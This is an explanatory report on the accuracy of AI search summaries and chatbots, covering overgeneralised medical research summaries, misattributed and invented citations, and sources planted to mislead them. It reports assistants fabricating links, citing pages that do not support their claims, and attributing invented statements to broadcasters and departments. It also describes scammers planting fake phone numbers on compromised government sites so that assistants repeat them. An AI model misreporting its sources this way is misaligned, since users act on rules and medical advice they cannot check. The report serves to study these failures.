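This audit might not have flagged any of the Guardian's three examples. The model would probably have skipped "avoid high-fat foods" because it is advice. It would have labelled a list of correct liver figures Clear, even without a warning about false reassurance. And if Google had cited the American Cancer Society, the claim that the Pap test is a test for vaginal cancer would have been supported.

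The physicians' criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used suggest how much a precision audit can miss. Of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. The criteria suit longer replies, so these figures probably overstate the role of omissions. Stated errors weren't rare, though. For 2,065 of the AI Overviews, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these summaries, 22.2% contained such a claim.

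### Whether better sources bring more faithful answers

Xu and colleagues also conclude that source quality and faithfulness are largely independent, so Google couldn't eliminate unsupported claims just by citing better pages. This is plausible because a model can add a detail from its training data whether its source is a government page or a blog.

A summary can also accurately repeat a bad source. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* describes an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before the match took place. Only one of the several sources it cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had Paul winning.

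The evidence that faithfulness is independent of source quality is thin, though. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.045 between the two, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They measured source quality with a published score that rates the credibility of news sites from 0 to 1 (Reuters gets 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407). But they don't explain whether they compared claims, summaries or topics, or how they handled the 39.5% of links to sites with no score.

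Xu and colleagues' own topic averages, however, suggest that source quality and faithfulness are related. The five topics with the most faithful summaries (health, politics, science, business and finance, and hobbies and leisure) are all among the six with the highest-scoring sources. Shopping and technology had low-scoring sources and less faithful summaries, even after excluding searches that depended on live data. They also observe that faithfulness tends to be higher where more authoritative text exists on a topic, which would be surprising if faithfulness were independent of source quality. Nineteen topics are too few to prove that better sources help, and topics differ in other ways, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that the near-zero correlation fully describes the relationship.

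A score for news sites is also a poor measure of how well Google uses official pages. By that score, the sites in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results (0.732 against 0.645), partly because the first page had far more social media. Agnoli and colleagues rated individual health pages on points such as whether they disclosed funding and whether they had a credentialed author or an official publisher. On four of six measures, the pages cited in AI Overviews scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results. AI Overviews also relied more on commercial health publishers and less on government health services and academic hospitals.

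Agnoli and colleagues also found little correlation between page quality and the physicians' scores: 0.10 for one of their two sets of quality criteria and −0.05 for the other. But these tests concern whether the answer was medically sound and complete, so they don't establish whether it was faithful to its sources.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI systems that search the web, notes that earlier researchers had measured faithfulness and source quality separately. It attributes the failures it found to a link between faithfulness, the type of source and the purpose of the question. If so, the correlation between source quality and faithfulness across all searches could be near zero even though better sources help with some kinds of question. A direct test would have the same model answer the same questions from better and worse pages, and count the unsupported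 claims in each set.

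## An experiment on how summaries of medical research lose their limits

The audit by Xu and colleagues couldn't detect dropped qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, came closer to measuring them. They asked ten language models to summarize abstracts and articles from leading journals, then checked whether the summaries' conclusions were broader than the originals'. Every model was given the correct text, so bad retrieval can't explain the results.

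Half of the 200 abstracts came from four medical journals (the Lancet, the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA and the BMJ) and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including Nature and Science. Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies, each of which a medical expert had already summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors.

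The ten models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles. Four of the models were in wide use at the start of 2024. The other six, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were current when the team tested them in March 2025. Developers have since replaced all ten, so their scores are out of date.

The requests came in three wordings. One asked only for a summary. Another added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

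Two researchers then labelled each text as generalised or restricted. A text counted as generalised if at least one statement about the results took one of three broad forms. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them and largely agreed (kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment measured how faithful the summaries were to the original texts, and nobody judged whether the broad conclusions were true.

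### Three ways a limit disappears

Some summaries turned a finding about the patients in a study into a generic, a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some" or "75%". An example is "Children like sweets", which could mean some, most or all children. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo, or dummy drug, through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who took 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week. A summary by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, so a doctor reading it can't tell that the evidence is limited to those conditions.

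Changing a finding from the past tense to the present can similarly extend it from the people in a study to everyone. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, and a reader with a heart condition could easily take that as a statement about her own heart. When ChatGPT-4o summarized a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, it also turned an association into a cause. In the abstract, each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but in the summary each one "lowers" the risk. The researchers labeled the change of tense, but the change from association to cause is arguably worse.

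The remaining change is from description to advice. One diet study called its results relevant to clinical practice, "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention", which means preventing further illness in people who already have heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients, especially men. Claude kept the patient group but lost the limit in the word "supporting", which offers the study as evidence for a decision that someone else will make. "Should be considered" recommends the decision, and "preferred" ranks the diet above others. This is a mild case, because the original was already close to a recommendation and Claude kept a hedge ("the findings suggest"). New advice was also rare, appearing in at most 5% of the older models' summaries.

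These forms overlap, since a generic is in the present tense by definition. For the older models, in every set of results, the number of newly generalised summaries matches the number that moved from past to present tense. Changing one word can therefore make a summary count as broader, as happened when DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome but changed "was associated" to "is associated".

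Whether it is an error to change the past tense to the present depends on what the summary is for, Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. Readers do respond to the tense, though. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people and two AI models research conclusions in different wordings and asked them to rate how widely each finding applied. On a five-point scale, past-tense versions scored about a third of a point lower than generics, and the drop was larger among psychologists than among laypeople. For an ordinary reader, then, a change of tense probably matters less than leaving out the dose or the group of patients, but the experiment counts them equally.

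### Rates by model

The six newer models summarised only the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already had a generalised conclusion, so each model could broaden the conclusions of at most 80.

| Model | Abstracts broadened, simple request | Abstracts broadened, accuracy request | Odds ratio against the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 | 39 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 | 9.0 |
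| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 | 1.3 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a generalised conclusion in the summaries with the odds in the originals. With the simple request, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries were generalised, counting those whose abstracts were broad to begin with:

Abstracts: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25

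Llama 3.3 summaries: 89 ÷ 11 ≈ 8.1

Odds ratio: 8.1 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 32

The published figure of 39 comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between texts, prompts and settings. Llama's summaries were about four and a half times as likely to be general (89 against 20), not 30 or 40 times as likely, as either figure might suggest. For all ten models together, the odds ratio was 2.0. Among the older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 had odds ratios of about 2.6, GPT-3.5 had 1.7 and Claude 2 had 0.9.

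Peters and Chin-Yee report that no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts, and they suggest using Claude to summarise science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only two. A model equally likely to broaden or narrow a conclusion would very rarely produce such an uneven split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds ratio is also almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise.

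### Against summaries by medical experts

People exaggerate research too, so the team compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not clearly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds ratio was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek.

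This was a demanding comparison because the Journal Watch writers are specialists addressing other specialists. A university press office promoting a discovery might do much worse. Journalists also drop qualifications. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts covered 600 summaries and no Llama model, and its result was an odds ratio of 4.85, which does not mean that oversimplification was five times as likely.

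### Asking for accuracy

In this experiment, telling the model to be accurate roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the simple request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide enough to include a slight increase or a tripling. Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek went from 29 broadened abstracts to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 14 to 8. The "step by step" wording made no clear difference overall.

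Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might cause them, much as people who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn against treating models as people.

Another possible explanation is that the instruction led to longer summaries. One broad statement was enough to make a whole summary count as generalised, so longer summaries would qualify more often even if the models wrote no differently. It's also doubtful that the instruction ruled out generalising, because a model can leave out a dose, or change "was" to "is", without writing anything it would label as inaccurate.

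Later experiments suggest that it helps to tell the model what to preserve. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, took 59 recommendations from European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, wrote a short case for each, and asked GPT-5.2 what to do. The content agreed with the guideline in 54 answers, but the firmness of the wording suited the recommendation and its evidence in only 44. Most of the mismatches involved the 15 weak recommendations, which guideline panels word cautiously because the right choice may vary between patients. GPT-5.2 worded only 5 of these appropriately and made others sound like orders. When the team told it to consider the strength of the recommendation and the evidence, and to adjust its wording to match, the number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56. The improvement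 is large, although the reviewers knew how strong each recommendation was and the model wasn't summarising a supplied text.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest result for sentences from scientific papers. Across five models, 50.6% of paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty cut this to 40.1%. The instruction to preserve certainty also removed most of the leaning towards greater certainty, so the remaining errors went in both directions.

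Neither team found that asking models to be careful backfired. But both teams measured certainty, and a model can keep every "may" in a text while leaving out which patients the finding applies to. The doubling in 2025 is best read as a warning about one vague instruction given to models that nobody needs to use now.

### Whether newer models do better

In 2025 the newer models were mostly worse. Peters and Chin-Yee think training may be responsible. Developers refine models using people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer confident statements that apply to everyone, a model learns to produce them. Models may also learn to overgeneralise from the papers they train on, because scientists often do it there. As support, the team point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, did better than most other new models, though this is thin evidence because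 it rests on one model.

ChatGPT-5's ratings in the study by Peters and colleagues fit the explanation better. When asked how best to report a moderately strong finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") in 52% of runs, and its stated reason was often that a direct statement would be easier for non-experts. Only 6% of the human participants chose it, and 64% preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched those of the humans. These are survey answers rather than summaries, and a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it writes a summary.

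Belem and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment on models from 2026. They had each model rewrite scientific findings as newspaper reports and paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. In one case, the original gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3, a smaller model, presented it as the explanation. The results for the three strongest models they tested are below.

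| Model | News version: certainty changed | News version: certainty raised | Radiology: certainty changed | Radiology: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

GPT-5.4 toned down science news about twice as often as it exaggerated it, but nearly all its changes to radiology sentences made them more certain. The larger Claude and Gemini models altered fewer news items than their smaller versions, but the larger GPT model did not. Claude was the safest choice in 2025 but has no clear advantage in this experiment.

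The judging model agreed with the average human opinion more closely than a typical individual did, although people agree rather poorly with each other about certainty. Journalists reporting the same kind of findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but the comparison isn't fair because they had more than a single sentence to work from.

The studies' results also conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at the lowest setting than at a typical one, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion at the lowest setting. Lowering the temperature is therefore an unreliable remedy, and most people using a chatbot or search engine can't change it anyway.

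Newer models don't reliably do better. Some make fewer changes of some kinds, but on the evidence up to mid-2026, none had stopped making them.

### Guidelines and patient information

The test with the source text most like an official page used a guide that NHS nurses consult when they prepare and inject medicines. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) asked GPT-4 to rewrite the guide's entries for 20 drugs more clearly without altering the content. Three pharmacists then compared the rewrites with the originals. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections (20%), a changed meaning in 18 (12%) and an addition in 7 (5%).

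Some of the changes were dangerous. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and "mg/mL" became "mg". Others resembled the shifts in research summaries, with a possible side effect sounding probable and a safety warning becoming weaker. The three pharmacists often disagreed about what mattered, and all of them agreed on only eight omissions. They rated the new versions easier to understand more often than the old ones, but noted that the model sometimes achieved this by leaving information out.

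Here too, the researchers tried to keep GPT-4's edits close to the original. Their prompt required a similarity score above 0.9 between the old and new text, though GPT-4 can't calculate such a score. Jones and colleagues later calculated the scores with separate software. The entry for the heart drug amiodarone got 0.95, among the highest, yet it was one of the four in which the pharmacists' objections clustered. The entry for levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, got 0.92 and had no faults. A condition can be a few words long, so losing it barely changes the score for the whole text.

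Other studies are more favourable. In *Large Language Model Simplification of Open Access Pediatric Strabismus Literature*, reviewers rated 81 of 85 simplified papers on children's squints as good for fidelity and none as poor. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result for summaries of a consensus on knee rehabilitation. Such ratings measure whether the key content was kept, so a summary could score well even if it dropped a dose limit or a "may". Patients also can't notice the loss of a detail they never knew about. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred the AI versions of medical reports to those written by professionals, but both expert reviewers found the human versions more complete.

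### From research papers to public pages

The rates in the 2025 experiment don't transfer to official pages. A page about a benefit or a symptom is already in the present tense and tells people what to do, so it would count as generalised under Peters and Chin-Yee's rules even before a model summarised it. In their data, GPT-4 Turbo added fewer generalisations where most of the abstracts were already generalised. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals (the full set minus the medical abstracts), 88 were generalised to begin with, and 91 of the summaries were. Among the medical abstracts, more of which still stated their limits, the number rose from 20 to 50.

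The loss of words that restrict a statement to a particular group does carry over. "People aged 66 or over get £200", from the invented heating grant, is a generic, and so is a "normal" liver range that leaves out age and sex. But leaving "through 26 weeks" out of a research summary overstates how much anyone knows, whereas leaving the care-home exception out of a benefits answer misinforms the people the exception covers. Readers may also make less allowance for a generic in a rule, because most people know that a treatment won't work for every patient but expect a payment rule to apply as written.

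Official pages have also been cut before an AI summarises them. *PlainMedScale* (2026), a collection of medical texts at several levels of difficulty, treats omission as part of simplifying and argues that a text's purpose determines what has to stay. It describes NHS pages as practical information organised around readers' likely concerns. Their writers have presumably removed much of what a patient could do without, so whatever an AI removes next is more likely to be needed. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to compare parts of the same scientific papers and found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A model working from an abstract starts with those stronger claims and may strengthen them further. When Belem and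 colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

Public pages are in some ways easier to summarise accurately. They're often short, and someone asking about one rule doesn't need a summary of everything else, so the model has less to compress. The NHS injection guide, where 20% of subsections had an omission, therefore gives a better hint of the risk than Llama's 71 abstracts out of 100. But the 20% comes from an old model rewriting technical instructions for nurses, and an omission counted even if only one pharmacist objected.

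## Answers that credit the wrong source

The models in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment each had one text to summarise, so it was clear where their statements should have come from. An AI search tool works from many pages and has to credit them, and it can credit the wrong page even when the statement is true. This matters more than usual with official pages, because a reader who sees a government department named beside a sentence has good reason to act on it, and she will follow the link if she wants to check a condition.

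The invented heating grant can illustrate the four main forms of misattribution.

| Form | What the reader sees | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupporting link | "You can claim online", with a link to the department's page | The page gives only a postal address |
| Blended sources | "According to the department, the grant is £200 and most claims take two weeks" | The two weeks come from a newspaper |
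| Unused source | The department's page in the list beside the answer | The model wrote the answer from a forum post |
| Invented or dead link | An address on the department's website | The page never existed, or the department has removed it |

Anyone can spot a link that doesn't support the answer by opening the page. It is much harder to prove that a cited source was unused, because the page may happen to agree with the answer, and only the company that runs the system can find out whether the model drew on it. Blending is hard to spot because the page supports part of the sentence, and a reader who finds the £200 on the department's page will probably stop checking.

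### NHS librarians test Google

NHS Knowledge and Library Services, whose librarians find evidence for doctors and nurses, had 13 volunteers test Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, an optional feature that gives a conversational answer instead of a list of links. Each volunteer first asked about the government's 10 Year Health Plan for England, using the question "what are the key parts of the NHS 10-year plan?" Each then made up one question that a health professional might bring to a library and one that a patient might. They compared the summaries with Google's ordinary results and with sources they trusted, such as BMJ Best Practice, a subscription reference work for clinicians.

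The summaries reliably included the plan's three main aims, such as moving care from hospitals into the community. Testers found NHS England, GOV.UK and NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, listed as sources alongside American organisations, news articles and private healthcare providers. The country a source comes from can change the answer, as it did with fat and pancreatic cancer.

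Some answers about the plan also used information from earlier ten-year plans and listed law firms and news sites among their sources. The library service accepts that this happened partly because the question gave no year, and that adding "2025" or asking for only UK sources might have helped. The script didn't test either change. But an ordinary person would ask the question this way, and only someone who already knew about the earlier plans would think to add the year. A summary of the current plan that includes a target from an old one misattributes that target, even though both documents are about the NHS.

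Testers also noticed that some listed sources seemed to contribute nothing of substance. For example, AI Mode had apparently consulted the Royal College of Nursing's guidance on safe staffing, but the answer included none of the useful information that one tester would have passed on to a library user. The guidance may still have confirmed a point that another source also made. But a respected organisation's name in the list is weak evidence that the answer reflects that organisation's advice.

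When testers repeated a question word for word, the answer's tone, level of detail and references changed. Fast-moving news may explain some of the changes Xu and colleagues saw, but a published ten-year plan doesn't change between two searches, so the variation here must come mostly from Google's system. The library service advises staff who use an AI answer to record the exact question, the output and the time, because a colleague who runs the search again may get different sources.

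A few answers didn't address the question asked. One tester asked what to do about a son who had been in contact with someone with meningitis. The summary covered diagnosis and treatment but left out what to do after contact.

The service then gave all 13 sets of notes to Microsoft's Copilot and compared its analysis with a human reviewer's. Copilot often presented one tester's remark as a "key theme" and didn't make clear how many people shared it. This is another kind of blending, because it attributes one person's opinion to the whole group.

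The tests produced no counts, so they can't show how often any of this happens. The librarians also reported that the information was usually accurate and that invented facts were rare. Their evidence is most useful on how answers mix sources and change between runs.

### Whether medical references support the answer

To measure how often cited pages fail to support an answer's statements, someone has to compare each statement with its source, and paying doctors to do this is expensive. Wu and colleagues automated the work in SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. One language model writes medical questions like those people post on health forums, and a chatbot answers them and supplies its sources. The software splits each answer into statements, and a model judges whether the sources support each one.

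The researchers tested the judging model against doctors. They reported for Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, that the model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but less so than it sounds, because a consensus evens out individual doctors' quirks and is easier to match than any one doctor's judgement.

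An early version of the study covered five leading models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models had trouble producing relevant sources, and a significant share of the sources from four of the five didn't exist. In discussing whether readers can trace health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that in the published study, a working link didn't guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved pages before writing.

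Companies have since replaced the models in that early version, so its results are out of date, but the problem remains. Agnoli and colleagues found a low rate of support in Google's health summaries as recently as September 2026. A separate audit of five chatbots also checked whether medical references were genuine, but it used questions designed to provoke errors, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use.

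*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a reference: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this reader and her purpose. Displaying a link usually settles only the first, and sometimes not even that. Adequacy is easy to forget because a checker like SourceCheckup can't assess it. Blood Cancer United's diet page exists and supports the advice to avoid fatty foods, but it is the wrong page to cite to a British patient with pancreatic cancer.

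### Invented and dead links

It is much easier to test whether a page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their software tried to open every link a model supplied. If a link failed, the software looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none.

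In a test of roughly 23,000 links from ten models answering the same research questions, between 5% and 18% of each model's links failed, and between 3% and 13% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's equivalent was only 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain this many invented links.

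The split between stale and invented links is uncertain because the archive is incomplete. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as conservative lower bounds. But their method would count a link as invented if a department had published the page and later taken it down without the archive ever saving it. That error pushes the rate up, and it could be common for obscure pages on official sites.

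The split between stale and invented links is still a clue to how a model produces them. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, so every failed link was apparently invented. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written some addresses themselves instead of copying them from pages they had found. A model with many stale links has more likely retrieved real pages through an out-of-date index. The reader sees the same error message either way, though with a stale link the information may once have been correct.

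Three newer models answered questions that experts had written in 32 fields. The table shows how many of their links failed.

| Model | Links per question | Failed, all fields | Failed, healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% | 5.3% |

At these rates, a healthcare answer from Claude with its usual 28 links would contain about five that didn't open. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on healthcare than it did overall, so Rao and colleagues overstate the problem when they call healthcare consistently problematic for all three models. Gemini gave the fewest links and had the lowest failure rate, so supplying more links didn't make each one more reliable.

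This form of misattribution is also the easiest for developers to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small tool that checks whether an address works, and let them revise their answers. Failed links fell to under 1% for each model, though in a separate count, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were still likely invented. The tool only helps a model that acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool also checks only whether a page opens, so a link to a page that doesn't support the answer would still pass.

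### Broadcasters credited with things they didn't report

A wrong credit can also harm the organisation it names. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request for the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

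Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers. For sourcing, they judged whether the source the assistant provided supported the claims in its answer. They also rated accuracy, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
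| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure. The rate for the other three together works out at about 18%.

Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The journalists found sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Gemini said one answer drew on NPR, the American public radio network, but none of the 11 links it supplied went to NPR. In an answer about bird flu, it wrongly counted BBC News as a health authority when it referred to the expert consensus "from the BBC News and other health authorities".

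The EBU thinks the opening request may have caused this, with Gemini adding the broadcaster's name to satisfy it without using the broadcaster's articles. If so, the 72% probably overstates how often Gemini misattributes information when people don't ask for a particular source. But many people ask what the NHS or the tax office says about something, which is a similar request.

The journalists came across all four forms of misattribution:

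- Perplexity credited Germany's ARD with describing Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as "authoritarian and illiberal". The ARD page it cited contained no such description. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, found so many links of this sort that it called them "ceremonial citations".
- Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" above facts that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies.
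- Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from VRT, another Belgian broadcaster, and referred to three. One of the others was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.
- Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links to pages that had never existed, some on the broadcasters' own websites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article.

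Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This kind of error is especially troubling for anyone who publishes rules, because official pages don't cover many situations. If a page on the heating grant never mentions lodgers, an answer that reads "according to the department, lodgers can't claim" would credit the department with a decision it never made.

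Some of the journalists may have marked harshly, because they were rating how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the broadcasters were campaigning for more control over it. The line between "some issues" and "significant issues" is also a matter of judgement, but neither problem explains a link to a page that doesn't exist.

News differs from official guidance in ways that affect how often AI answers have problems. Stories change by the hour, accounts conflict, and the test questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A question about a fee or a deadline is more like the World Cup question. However, readers can often compare a news story with other outlets' reports. A department often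 makes the rule it publishes, so if an answer attributes a false condition to it, there may be nowhere else to check.

In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37% by the time of this study. The 2025 results still seem to be the latest. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gave the same 45% and 31% in July, when the EBU called for AI companies to be held accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news.

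### Fake pages about official rules

An answer can also correctly credit a fake source. A scammer might copy a department's website or publish an article announcing an invented rule, and an AI answer might then repeat the contents. Few well-documented cases involve official bodies, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

The clearest case comes from Australia, where fake articles about new road rules spread in late 2025. The supposed rules included a night-time curfew for drivers over 60 and a fine for sipping water in the car. The Australian Department of Infrastructure published the transcript of a radio interview about them with the transport minister, Catherine King. The presenter, Hamish Macdonald of the broadcaster ABC, told her that when his team googled whether the rules were real, Google's AI repeated the fake rules because it was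 drawing on the fake articles.

King described many furious emails about the curfew, largely from her own constituents. Some of the people who believed the false claim had read it on websites they already knew, but the original owners had let the domain names lapse and someone else had taken them over. King pointed out that the states set rules of this kind, not the federal government. State transport websites are the place to check.

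This is a presenter's description. It includes no copy of the AI's answers and doesn't show that the articles imitated a government page. It's still worrying that the search supported the hoax, because searching is a sensible way to check whether a rule is real.

Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare, welfare payments and child support, also warns in a notice updated in July 2026 that AI search summaries can include false information from fake, outdated and scam websites. It advises people to check the details on its own site. The notice gives no examples, so it is better evidence of the agency's concern than of how often this happens.

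Checking that a page is on an official site doesn't always help. In 2025 ZeroFox, a security company, found documents with fake customer service numbers on genuine government and university websites, including that of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The company concluded that the campaign led AI systems to treat the numbers as credible. That December another security company, Aurascape, reported that AI assistants were giving out scammers' phone numbers as official airline reservation lines, partly because of text planted on compromised government and university sites. The scammers were impersonating businesses and used the public bodies only for their reputation. But a system that trusts every page with a government address would be vulnerable to the same tactic, so a developer who restricts a chatbot to official pages has to choose individual pages as well as the domain.

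Other cases fit only part of the pattern. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* describes how spammers took over a US health department domain for vaccine advice and filled it with thousands of AI-generated articles. Most were about subjects such as video games and restaurants, so they were unlikely to turn up in an answer about vaccines. TechRadar's *Hackers are now mimicking government websites using AI* covers near-perfect copies of Brazilian government sites, including a portal for driving licence applications. The criminals pushed the copies up the search rankings, but TechRadar doesn't report that any AI answer cited them.

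AI tools have recommended copies of commercial sites. In the UK, National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* warns about cloned shops that take payment for goods that never arrive, and that receive hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. Fox News reported that when a user asked Perplexity for the login page of Wells Fargo, an American bank, the top result was a fake. AI tools could presumably recommend a copy of a tax office's login page too, though neither source includes an example.

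AI tools cite machine-written pages that aren't fraudulent far more often than fraudulent ones. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. The software classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share in answers about the environment.

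Such pages may be accurate, and the detector may have misjudged some of them. The risk is that one model drops a condition from an official page, a website publishes the result, and a second model cites the website as an independent source. In an extreme case from the broadcasters' tests, Gemini wrote that the Danish and Greenlandic governments had consistently said Greenland was not for sale, and linked to another Gemini answer as its source.

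## Testing chatbots on 22,000 questions that GOV.UK answers

An AI answer can cite a genuine page and still get the rule wrong. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, worked with NASA and university researchers to test how accurately models state the rules for UK public services. They built the test, CitizenQuery-UK, from GOV.UK, the government's main website. In February 2026, Majithia and colleagues published scores for 11 models, all of which answered from memory.

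A typical answer scores about 0.9 out of 1, but an answer can get full marks under the scoring formula even if it leaves out an exception.

### How the team built the test

The researchers collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then wrote questions that a UK resident might ask, each with an expected answer based only on the page. It wrote each question for an invented person with an age, region, income and level of education. The team guided the model with posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, to make the wording natural. This produced 22,066 pairs of questions and answers on 16 subjects, from benefits to driving. The expected answers average about 500 characters (four or five sentences).

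The published results do not cover most of the 22,000 questions. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and the four ChatGPT models answered only 500.

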